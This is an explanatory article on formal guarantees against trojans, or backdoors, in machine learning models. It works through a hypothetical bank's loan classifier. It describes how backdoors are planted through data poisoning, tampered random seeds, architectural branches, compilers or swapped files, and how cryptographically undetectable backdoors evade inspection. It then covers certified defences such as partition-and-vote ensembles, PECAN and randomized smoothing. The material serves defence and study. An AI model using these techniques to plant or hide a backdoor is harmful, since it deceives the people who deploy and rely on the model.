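# Formal guarantees against trojans in machine learning models

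## What a trojan is and what a guarantee against one would say

A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a machine learning model and that appears only on certain inputs. The trigger is the input, or the change to an ordinary input, that sets it off. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Many papers call this a "backdoor". Researchers first demonstrated trojans in image classifiers in 2017 and have since planted them in language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. They justify most defences by testing them against known attacks and reporting how often they work. A smaller body of work offers formal guarantees, which are proofs that a stated harm cannot happen as long as the attacker stays within stated limits.

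*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The company returns a model that does well on the bank's tests. But the company also secretly knows how to alter the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves anyone, and it sells this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service. For example, an applicant refused a loan of 20,000 could ask for 20,013 and be approved.

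Their formal definition consists of two algorithms. The first, a dishonest training procedure, outputs a classifier h and a secret key. The second takes an applicant's data x and the key, and produces a new input x′ that differs from x by at most a fixed amount γ and for which h(x′) = −h(x), where +1 stands for approval and −1 for refusal. This small change can differ from one application to the next, so the trigger need not be a fixed pattern, like a sticker on a road sign.

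A model can give strange answers without having a trojan. A badly trained model may refuse everyone from one postcode without anybody having planned it. Most classifiers also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone finds by searching a finished, untampered model for small changes that flip its answer. From the outside these look a lot like triggers, but nobody planted the weakness they exploit. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that anyone can search for an adversarial example, while exploiting their kind of trojan requires the key. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe how this confusion caused problems in a US intelligence research programme. Its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and the competing detectors kept raising false alarms over ordinary misclassifications, even though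 the team had tried to prevent this by making the models accurate and robust.

### Where a trojan can get in

The company in the loan example controls everything, but an attacker can succeed with much less control. Suppose the bank trains its own model, and a dishonest employee adds some invented applications to the records, all with the same odd ending to the requested amount and all marked as good loans. The model learns to associate that ending with good loans, along with learning its real task. In this kind of attack, called data poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the training examples. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that worked with 0.005% of the examples poisoned, or 50 in a million. Some attacks leave every label correct, so a person checking the records would find nothing wrong with any one of them. Attackers can also poison data taken from the web, because large datasets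 are often spread over many domains, and whoever buys an expired domain decides what later downloads from it contain.

An insider can also alter the training code without touching the data. Training uses random numbers, chiefly to set the initial weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for certain simple networks, an attacker can plant a trojan by tampering only with these numbers. So the bank could receive a valid proof that the company ran exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still own a trojaned model, because the proof didn't establish that the numbers were random.

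Someone with write access to the finished model can edit the weights directly, without any training. Many firms keep their models on shared cloud platforms. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that weak isolation between accounts on Hugging Face, a large public model repository, let them reach other customers' private models.

A trojan can also be in a model's architecture, the graph of operations through which the data flow, rather than in its weights. For instance, an extra branch can do nothing until a pattern appears and then override the output. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey of such attacks by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), cites an experiment in which Langford and colleagues wiped all the weights of a network with this kind of trojan and retrained it on clean images. The trojan still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary trojan, stored in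 the weights, worked less than 2% of the time after the same treatment. A compiler can also add the branch after training, when it translates the model into code for a particular chip. Ken Thompson described the general method for ordinary software in 1984. A corrupt compiler adds the trojan to programs whose source code is clean, so reading the source does not help.

Finally, an attacker can target delivery, either by swapping the copy of the maker's model that the bank downloads or by offering a tampered copy under a nearly identical name, as the PoisonGPT demonstration did.

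It is unclear how often trojans occur outside laboratories. The security firm Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 alerts of all kinds, including some for suspicious branches in the architecture. According to Childress and colleagues, however, nobody had publicly shown that any of those branches could be triggered. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers had not yet been found in the wild, but warned against taking comfort from their absence.

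The guarantees a defender can prove depend on how the attacker inserted the trojan and how much the defender can see. The table lists the main combinations, with the bank as defender.

| Situation | What the attacker controls | What the defender sees | Who chooses the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank trains its own model on data from outside | Some of the training examples | All the data, the training run and the model | The attacker, usually before training |
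| The bank hands over its data and accepts whatever model comes back | Architecture, code, random numbers and weights | Only the answers to queries (black-box access) | The attacker, possibly a new trigger for each input |
| The bank prescribes the data, architecture and training procedure | At least the random numbers, and more if nobody checks the run | All weights and code (white-box access) | The attacker, possibly a new trigger for each input |
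| The bank downloads a finished model | Everything up to publication | Weights and architecture, seldom the training data | The attacker |
| The bank uses someone else's compiler | The translation into runnable code | Clean source and weights, and the compiled file if it looks there | The attacker, when writing the compiler |
| An intruder swaps the file in transit | The delivered file | The file, and a fingerprint of the original if the maker published one | The attacker |
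| An idealised detection problem from learning theory | The model, but not the choice of trigger | The model and each incoming input | Chance |

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) describes two motives for outsourcing training, which correspond to the two rows on outsourced training. A bank without expertise supplies data and tests the model it gets back. A bank that has the expertise and lacks only the computing power can specify the model and examine every weight. This gives the expert bank far more information, but a dishonest trainer can still use the random numbers to plant a trojan.

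The last column matters because an attacker who has studied the bank's detector can pick the trigger it handles worst. A theorem about randomly drawn triggers, however good its numbers, gives no guarantee against that attacker.

### Why a good test score proves little

The natural way for the bank to check the model is to set aside some past applications whose right answers it knows and test the model on them. Suppose it tests 10,000 and the model gets every one right. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So the bank can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on no more than about 3 in 10,000 applications of the kind it sampled. This guarantee still allows 300 failures in a million applications, and it covers only applications that turn up in the ordinary course of business.

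Now suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit value in some field. A randomly filled field holds it with probability 2^−64, or about 5 in 10^20. Ten thousand tests have practically no chance of finding it, and at a billion random tests a second, finding it would take about 585 years on average. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple trojan whose trigger has to satisfy n yes-or-no conditions set by a secret random string. Any input the bank tries satisfies them all with probability 2^−n, so k tests find the trigger with probability at most k · 2^−n. The probability is over the choice of the secret, so the bank gains nothing by picking its test inputs cleverly in advance.

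The company's paying customers deliberately type the trigger into their applications, so a failure rate averaged over honest applicants doesn't measure how often the model fails on theirs. Lowering that rate from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in a million would not change this.

Instead of sampling, the bank could search for a trojan by looking for small changes to each application that flip the answer, or by examining the model's weights. Searches find many trojans, but some are undetectable, meaning that no efficient search of a given kind will find them. The experimental record for searches in general is also hard to interpret. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers proposing defences, published between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the trojan around it. The rest considered only attacks designed without knowledge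 of the defence.

Defences of this sort fail later because each exploits some regularity in the attacks of its day, usually one that is convenient for the attacker but not necessary. Many detectors, for example, look for a small patch of the image that drastically changes the output. Reese and colleagues countered them with triggers that tint the whole picture, like a sepia filter, and so leave no patch to find. Defences can also fail without a new attack if the setting is harder. When Abad and colleagues reran representative defences on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one of them both stopped the trojans and kept the model useful. Goldwasser and colleagues call the exchange of attacks and defences a cat-and-mouse game. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of those colleagues, told Quanta Magazine that it reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s,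 before the field had proofs. A proof ends the exchange, but only within the limits it states, so it matters exactly what has been proved.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Most people in the bank's position would ask for a proof that *this model has no trojan*. This is the most ambitious of the four claims because it covers every possible input. It is also the hardest to state, because it needs a standard for what the model should answer on each input, and the bank bought a model because it had no such standard. Nor can anyone tell from the weights whether a flaw was planted deliberately. Honestly trained models also pick up exploitable shortcuts, such as always linking cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. Workable versions of the claim either restrict the trigger (for example, no change to fewer than a set number of pixels alters the answer) or compare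 the model with one that an honest trainer would have produced.

The claim that *this input is not a trigger* covers one application, checked when it arrives. A bank can tolerate a trojaned model if a detector rejects every application that contains a trigger, but the bank learns nothing from these checks about the model or about later applications. A theorem of this type must bound both the rate at which the detector misses triggers and the rate at which it rejects honest customers, since a detector could avoid missing any triggers by rejecting every application.

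Another guarantee is that *this prediction would be the same without the poisoned data*, which is a counterfactual about training. Let D be the records the bank meant to have and D′ the records it actually has, where the two differ in at most r examples. If f_D is the model trained on D, the guarantee for applicant x is that f_D(x) = f_D′(x). A proof that this holds for every possible D within that limit is a certificate, and the largest r for which the proof holds is the certified radius of that prediction. If one applicant's radius is 50, an attacker with 50 bad records could not have changed her result, but the certificate guarantees nothing if the attacker had 51. The radius can vary between applicants, so another applicant's may be only 3.

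The equation also holds when x carries a trigger, so within the radius, an application with the trigger gets the same answer the clean model would have given, though that answer may still be wrong. The bank also has to train the model itself, or have good evidence of how someone else trained it, because the certificate covers tampering with some of the data but not with the training procedure.

Finally, *these weights came from this training run* is a claim about provenance, tying the weights to particular data, code and random numbers. A company can truthfully prove this even if it trained on poisoned data. The proof lets the bank examine the data and code, which it has a better chance of understanding than the weights. If those are clean and the random numbers were generated honestly, nobody has planted a trojan through the training run, although the model may still have learned an accidental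 correlation like the one between cows and grass.

### Kinds of proof, and kinds of closeness

Proofs of these claims differ in how they can fail. Some are deterministic, meaning that the prediction does not change as long as no more than r records are corrupted. They can fail only if that assumption is false, for example because the attacker corrupted r + 1 records.

Others, such as the accuracy test, are statistical and allow a small probability of error, which comes from the defender's own sampling. The bank chooses its confidence level, but higher confidence requires a looser bound or more samples. The 10,000 clean tests that gave a bound of 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence give a bound of about 6.9 in 10,000 at 99.9%. The attacker's skill does not affect such a guarantee, provided he cannot predict or influence the sampling.

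A third kind of guarantee rests on the cryptographic assumption that some problem is too hard for any feasible computer to solve. Its author shows that anyone who broke the guarantee could use the same method to solve the problem, for instance to find short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, rely on the scrutiny that such assumptions received while cryptographers were choosing standards to withstand quantum computers, which seems reasonable. The same hardness that can keep the company from forging evidence about its training run can also keep the bank from finding the company's trojan.

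Several of the later arguments depend on whether anyone can tell a trojaned model from an honestly trained one. Training is random, so these arguments compare two probability distributions over models, P for the honest trainer and Q for the dishonest one. P and Q can be close in two standard senses.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event: TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, with the maximum over all sets A of models. Any yes-or-no test defines the set of models on which it answers yes, so no test can have a greater advantage than this distance, however long it runs. If the distance is 0.01 and someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to hand the bank an honest or a trojaned model, the bank's best possible guess is right 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that if honest training gives 99% accuracy, the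 tampered version gives at least 99% minus the distance. The bound loosens if the bank receives many independently trained models from the same company. With fifty models and a distance of 0.01 for each, the advantage could in principle grow to 1 − 0.99^50, or almost 0.4.

Computational indistinguishability is a weaker requirement in one respect, because it considers only efficient tests. Goldwasser and colleagues use the usual definition, in which a security parameter n measures the size of the problem and a test may run for any time polynomial in n. The test's advantage, |Pr[test outputs yes on P] − Pr[test outputs yes on Q]|, must be negligible, which means smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough.

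Two distributions can pass this test while being almost completely different. A pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 bits can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so its total variation distance from true randomness is at least 1 − 2^−128, just short of the maximum of 1. Someone with unlimited time could tell its outputs from random strings by listing them all, but if the generator is good, nobody can tell them apart in practice.

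A small total variation distance is not always a stronger guarantee than computational indistinguishability. A distance of 0.01 holds against unlimited computing power, but it is not negligible, and a bank that buys enough models might eventually notice the difference. Under computational indistinguishability, the advantage shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in n, but only against feasible tests, only if the assumption holds, and only as n grows. The definition alone doesn't give a numerical bound for a particular network with a particular key length.

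## Splitting the training data and voting

A bank that trains its own model can protect itself against bad records without knowing which ones they are. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed splitting the training data into many parts, training a separate model on each part and letting the models vote. Each record influences only one vote, so an attacker who controls a few records controls only a few votes. The resulting certificate is deterministic, needs no cryptographic assumption and holds whatever the bad records look like.

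### From votes to a certified radius

The bank first picks a number k and sorts its records into k parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any record into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by k determines the part. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. Such a crude rule works because the only requirement is that a record's part depend on that record alone. If the bank instead assigned records to the parts in rotation, an attacker could insert one at the start, shift all the others into new parts and change every model at once.

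Next, the bank trains one model on each part. Training has to be deterministic, so that the same records always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the records within each part and fixed the random seed. They also had to correct the training code they started from, because it scaled every image by constants computed from the whole training set. One poisoned image could therefore have slightly changed all k models, and the proof would have failed.

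To classify an application, the bank runs all k models and takes the most common answer. Suppose k is 250, and 160 models vote to refuse, 60 to approve and 30 to refer the case to a clerk. Inserting or deleting one record changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. The attacker does best by turning a refusal into an approval, which narrows the gap of 100 between them by 2, while turning a referral into an approval narrows it by only 1. After 49 such changes to refusals, the count is 111 to 109, and the bank still refuses. After 50, it is 110 to 110. Levine and Feizi number the classes and break ties in favour of the smaller number, so the bank still refuses if "refuse" has a smaller number than "approve". The certified radius is 50 in that case and 49 otherwise.

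In general, if class c wins with n_c votes, the radius is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all rival classes c′, and t_c′ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. Levine and Feizi's theorem guarantees the same answer from any training set that differs from the bank's by at most ρ insertions and deletions. The bank can apply this to the records it actually has, poisoned or not. If the clean set is within ρ changes of them, training on the clean set would have given the same answer.

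Altering a record counts as two changes because it removes the old version from one part of the bank's data and may add the new version to another. A radius of 50 therefore covers 50 invented applications but only 25 altered ones.

The calculation pessimistically assumes that a single change is enough to flip any model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops this assumption for attackers who only change labels. It uses white-box knowledge of the voting models to get a tighter certificate for the ensemble.

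Some data don't come as separate records. In a payment network, for example, each link belongs to two accounts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to such graphs, provided that tampering with one item cannot move another into a different part. Its hash function assigns each link to a part based on the features of the two nodes it joins. The guarantee therefore covers tampering with links and labels, but it requires the features to be clean.

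### How large the radii are

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The median radius in the table is the largest number of insertions and deletions at which the method still classifies at least half of the test images correctly with a certificate.

| Training data | Models (k) | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
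|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 images | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The best median radius for digits is about 0.85% of the training set, but for the photographs it is 0.018%. A few dozen digits are enough to train a passable model, so the data can be split among thousands of models. Photographs are harder to learn from. With 250 models, each CIFAR-10 model sees about 200 pictures and is right only 35% of the time, so the votes are spread across classes. With k models, even a unanimous vote has a radius of at most k/2. A large radius therefore requires many models, but adding models makes each one less accurate. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10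 was right only 44.52% of the time, so no median radius existed.

These figures assume that the attacker can choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image. A real attacker must choose one set before the bank trains its model, so he probably could not corrupt all the uncertified predictions at once.

The radii are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. In Levine and Feizi's variant for this case, every model learns from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 such models had 89.02% accuracy and a median radius of 392 changed labels. To rely on this guarantee, the bank would have to trust the application forms, but not the recorded verdicts. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker can also edit the forms, as he does when he writes a trigger into them.

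### Random and overlapping parts

Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the data, so the samples can overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it gives certificates too. In the simplest case, the attacker alters r of n records and each model draws s records with replacement. A sample then misses all the altered records with probability (1 − r/n)^s. If n is 60,000 and r and s are both 100, this is about 0.846, so the attacker can influence at most 15.4% of the possible samples. This can lower the winner's share of the vote and raise the runner-up's by at most 15.4 percentage points each, so the attacker cannot overturn a lead of more than about 31 points.

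Jia and colleagues showed that their threshold is the best possible without assumptions about how the individual models learn. On MNIST, they certified that 91.1% of test images would be classified correctly even if an attacker modified, deleted or inserted 100 training examples.

The bank cannot train a model on every possible sample, so it estimates the vote shares from the models it does train. That makes the certificate statistical, with a small chance of error. Reusing the same models for many customers uses up the permitted error, and eventually the bank has to train new ones. Levine and Feizi also report larger median radii than bagging achieves on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

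*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces finite aggregation, which keeps the deterministic hash but lets the training sets overlap in a fixed pattern. The method divides the data into more and smaller parts and gives each part to several models. One bad record now reaches several models, but there are proportionally more models, and the defender knows which ones each record can reach. The attacker has to change votes in fixed groups, which usually include some votes that do him little good, rather than choosing the most useful votes one at a time. Finite aggregation raised the share of images with a certificate by up to 3.05% on MNIST, 3.87% on CIFAR-10 and 4.77% on GTSRB, a modest gain for training several times as many models.

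### The trigger can work without the poison

All of these certificates compare two training sets on the same input, trigger included. A certificate for the applicant who asks for 20,013 does not guarantee that she would get the same answer if she asked for 20,000, because that is a different input with its own votes and radius. If models trained on clean records also react to the odd ending, the trigger works without any poisoning, and the certificate still holds.

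*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting stops trojans only if the trigger would fail against a model trained on clean data. That condition is plausible for a meaningless string of digits, but much less so if the attacker builds the trigger from features that already strongly influence the model's output.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) tested a trojan of this kind in malware detection. The data set, EMBER, has 600,000 training programs, each described by 2,351 features. The attacker edits the features of some harmless programs that most influence the detector, so that it learns to treat the new values as signs of harmlessness, and later gives malware the same values. Poisoning 0.1% of the training set and changing three features let 67.16% of the malware past an undefended detector.

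Zhang and colleagues then defended the detector with deep partition aggregation, using 3,000 models and rejecting every answer whose radius was too small to cover the poison. The ensemble still classified 33.91% of the malware as harmless. Levine and Feizi's theorem applies to each of those answers, so an ensemble trained on the clean data would have misclassified the same files. Some of them might have passed even without a trigger, but for the rest, the three edited features were enough to fool the ensemble without the poison.

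### Certifying every vote against the trigger

Zhang and colleagues' defence, PECAN, adds a check on the input. It splits the data and trains the models as before. When an input arrives, a verification tool tries to prove, for each model separately, that no permitted change to the input would alter that model's answer. For example, the permitted changes might be all edits to at most three features. For malware, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, which calculates bounds on a network's output over all permitted inputs. If the bounds are too loose to prove that the answer would stay the same, the model abstains, even though it may be robust.

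Let N₁ be the number of models that vote for the winner and pass the check, N₂ the number that vote for the runner-up and pass, and N₃ the number that abstain. The attacker can use the trigger to turn every abstaining model against the winner, and r insertions or deletions let him turn r more. The winner keeps at least N₁ − r votes, and the runner-up gets at most N₂ + N₃ + r. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as r is no more than

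⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is again 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 130 of the bank's 160 votes to refuse pass the check, along with 45 of the 60 votes to approve and 20 of the 30 others. The remaining 55 models abstain. The radius falls from 50 to (130 − 45 − 55)/2 = 15, or to 14 if ties go the other way, but the certificate now covers the poison and the trigger together. A radius of 0 would protect against the trigger only if nobody had poisoned the data. If the numerator is negative, PECAN gives no certificate.

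Zhang and colleagues tested the method against trojans planted in two image data sets and in EMBER. One of the image data sets, CIFAR10-02, contains two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Certified accuracy here means the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius large enough to cover the actual poisoning.

| Data set | Training examples poisoned | Triggered inputs misclassified, no defence | Triggered inputs misclassified, PECAN | Certified accuracy, triggered inputs | Certified accuracy, clean inputs |
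|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-02 | 0.2% (20) | 95.54% | 0.87% | 22.86% | 69.60% |
| MNIST | 0.2% (120) | 84.93% | 0.46% | 80.93% | 74.92% |
| EMBER | 0.1% (600) | 67.16% | 2.19% | 29.46% | 42.44% |

PECAN gave no answer on most of the remaining inputs. The budgets in these tests were close to the most the vote could tolerate. On CIFAR10-02, for instance, 20 altered images count as 40 changes and there were 100 models, so an answer qualified only if at least 90 models voted for it and passed the check. On clean malware data, PECAN abstained 56.42% of the time, whereas the undefended detector always answered and was right 98.37% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues forced PECAN to answer every time, 25.47% of the triggered malware went undetected.

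The 2.19% that got through with a certificate is consistent with the theorem, because PECAN trained on clean data would have made the same errors on those programs without the trigger.

The MNIST row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the low error rate there came from voting alone. The image tests used a different checking tool, PatchGuard++, with an adjustable threshold, and the setting that scored best on MNIST made PECAN equivalent to deep partition aggregation.

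A rival method, feature partition aggregation, did better on EMBER. It gives each model some of the features of every example, instead of all the features of some examples. It let through only 0.72% of the triggered malware, with 76.41% accuracy on clean data. But it gives no protection against inserted records or changed labels, and it abstained on every input in both image tests.

BagFlip, an earlier certificate that covers both poison and trigger, adds random noise to the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that it could flip 20% of the pixel values on MNIST but only 5% of the features on CIFAR-10 and EMBER before the models became too inaccurate. PECAN had higher certified accuracy than BagFlip on CIFAR-10 and EMBER. With stronger network architectures, however, BagFlip could certify some MNIST images when the attacker had modified between 0.98% and 1.63% of the training set, while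 PECAN could certify none.

### What no learner can beat

Learning theory limits what any defence against poisoning can achieve, with or without voting. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can tamper with the bank's training data and cares only about his own application. In the paper's model, the attacker sees all n training records and the target application, then replaces up to a share η of the records. Hanneke and colleagues study how often the bank must get such an application wrong.

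The answer depends on how rich a class of rules the bank considers. Suppose it considers only rules of the form "approve if income exceeds some threshold". For any one applicant, it can choose a threshold that approves him or one that refuses him. But given two applicants with different incomes, no threshold approves the poorer and refuses the richer. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of applicants that the rules can label in every possible way, so here d is 1. For rules that compare a weighted sum of ten quantities with a threshold, d is 11.

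Hanneke and colleagues first assume that some rule in the class makes no mistakes on the clean population. They prove that the smallest error any learner can guarantee is then proportional to dη. More precisely, there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that some learner always keeps its error below c₁dη once n is at least 1/η, while for some populations every learner's error is at least the smaller of c₂dη and 1%. Neither bound depends on n, so collecting more records doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same.

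To see roughly why the error cannot be lower, suppose there are d types of applicant that the rules can label in every possible way, each making up slightly less than a share η of the population. The attacker can then overwrite every training record of the target applicant's type. The records of the other types contain no information about how to label this one, so the bank has to guess and is wrong half the time. Since the target could belong to any of the d types, the total error is around dη/2.

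Splitting and voting achieves the best possible rate. Hanneke and colleagues divide the records into about 7ηn parts and train one model on each. With 60,000 records and η = 0.1%, the attacker can replace 60 records, and there are 420 parts of about 143 records each. Each replacement stays in the same part and so affects only one model, which means the attacker can corrupt at most one model in seven. The attack succeeds only if at least 5/14 of the models were already wrong about the target. A good learner's average error after training on m clean records is at most proportional to d/m, which is proportional to dη when m is 1/(7η). The share of targets on which at least 5/14 of the models are wrong is at most 14/5 of that average, so it is also at most proportional to dη.

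For the ten-quantity rule and η = 0.1%, dη is 1.1%. With a hundred quantities it would be 10.1%. The true limits are these numbers times constants that Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise, so the theorem is more useful for predicting how the error grows than how large it is. It is of little use for a large neural network, whose VC dimension is typically so high that dη exceeds 1. The theorem also assumes that the attacker does not change the target input. An attacker with a trigger can change that input as well as the training data, so the lower limit on the error still applies, but the guarantee does not.

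In real loan records, no rule is perfect, because applicants with identical forms can turn out differently. Hanneke and colleagues show that in this setting, for any deterministic learner, there is a population on which the attacker can raise its error to at least about twice that of the best rule. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that a randomised learner can avoid this doubling. It picks a rule at random, strongly favouring those with few mistakes, a technique also used in differential privacy. The lowest achievable error then exceeds that of the best rule by about √(dη), up to constants and logarithmic factors. If dη is 1.1%, the square root is about 10.5%, so the attacker can do much more damage when the data are noisy. The result holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers in advance.

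*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that comes closer to the behaviour of actual networks. Under this conjecture, if a task takes at least m clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/m poisoned ones. If it is right, deep partition aggregation and finite aggregation are optimal up to a constant factor, provided that the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Larger radii would then have to come mainly from models that need less data. This fits the results for changed labels, where the radius on CIFAR-10 rose sharply once each model needed only a few labels.

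### What the guarantee costs

Training many models can be quick, because each one sees little data. Levine and Feizi's 3,000 models for recognizing digits took about 16 seconds each, or 13.5 hours in total on one graphics processor, and they could be trained in parallel. But every later prediction requires running all the models, and PECAN also has to verify each model on each input. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a stronger verification tool would take 42 minutes to certify one small photograph with a hundred networks of a standard modern type.

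An attacker who cannot make PECAN's vote return a wrong answer may still be able to make it abstain. A bank could send applications to a clerk when PECAN abstains, but a malware scanner that has to decide immediately would need another fallback.

The radius is a number of examples, so its usefulness depends on how easily an attacker can add them. The bank may be confident that no employee could slip in 50 false loans unnoticed, but a developer who trains on text from the web can't assume anything similar. Researchers have planted trojans in language models with only a few hundred documents. To certify even a unanimous answer against 250 inserted documents, the developer would have to train at least 500 language models, each on no more than about 1/500 of the text.

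## Bounding how far poisoned data can move the trained model

The voting certificates assume that even a slight change to a record lets the attacker control the vote of the model trained on it. But a slight change usually has little effect on the trained model, as when a dishonest employee raises one applicant's recorded income by 5%. A bank that could prove this would not have to treat the whole model as compromised, or split its data into parts too small to learn from.

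There are three main ways to prove such a bound. The bank can add enough random noise to its records to mask small alterations. It can train in a way that limits how far any one record moves the weights, a technique from privacy research. Or it can train as usual and calculate which weights the attacker could have produced.

### Adding noise to the records

Randomized smoothing began as a defence for models that are already trained. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise makes two slightly different inputs hard to tell apart, so the classifier's answers to them cannot differ much.

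Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and the classifier then gives its most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The most common answer stays the same for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these numbers are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 1.28σ. To see why, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the input, with 90% of the cloud in the region where the classifier gives its usual answer. Moving the input does the most damage if that region ends at a flat wall 1.28 standard deviations away, straight ahead. A move of 1.28σ then puts the centre of the cloud on the wall, and the usual answer is down to half.

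*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) moves the noise to the training set. It treats training and prediction as a single function of the training set and a test input, so the whole training set becomes one long input. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, this input has about 47 million coordinates. The defender trains N classifiers, each on a copy of the training set with fresh noise added to every coordinate, and lets them vote. The formula for R still holds, but R is now a distance between entire training sets. If an attacker changes r images, each by a distance of at most u, the distance between the original and poisoned training sets is at most u√r.

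With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.64. The certificate then covers 41 images changed by 0.1 each, or about one grey level per pixel. It does not cover even one image changed by 1, which is equivalent to turning a single black pixel white. To cover 100 such images, the defender would need noise with σ = 7.8, almost eight times the full range from black to white, and the classifiers would learn almost nothing from the noisy images.

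As with bagging, the defender has to estimate p_A and p_B from the votes. If 900 of 1,000 classifiers agree, the defender can use a standard interval for proportions to conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.867. To keep that confidence across 10,000 test images and ten classes together, each bound can have at most a one in 100 million chance of failing, which lowers the bound on p_A to about 0.84. The certificate holds only if the attacker chose the poisoned data without knowing the noise.

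A trojan also needs a trigger in the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that RAB's definition of robustness does not cover an attacker who changes both the training data and the test input. The formula is easy to extend to this case. The defender also adds noise to the test input and treats it as one more record, so r changes of size u in the training data and a trigger of size v give a total distance of √(ru² + v²).

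*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, by Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), examined the same idea at about the same time and found that it worked in theory, but that existing methods of adding noise gave only limited protection. RAB's weakness is that it keeps every poisoned record in every training run, so the noise has to cover all of them together.

### Sampling first, then adding noise

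BagFlip, the certificate that PECAN was compared with on malware, combines bagging with noise. Bagging keeps most of the poison out of any one model's sample, and BagFlip then replaces some of the feature values and labels in that sample with random ones. It measures an attack by how many values were changed, regardless of the size of each change, which suits triggers that completely overwrite a few features. It treats the label as one more feature, so it can handle false labels only if the number of classes equals the number of values a feature can take. For example, it cannot certify against false labels on ten digits if the pixels are black and white, because each pixel has only two possible values.

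*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines these methods in one calculation. The defender sets four limits on the attacker: how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far the features of each can move, whether its label can change, and how far the test input can move. The attacker may not insert or delete examples. The defender also chooses a sampling method and a type of noise, and the framework calculates whether the prediction holds within those limits.

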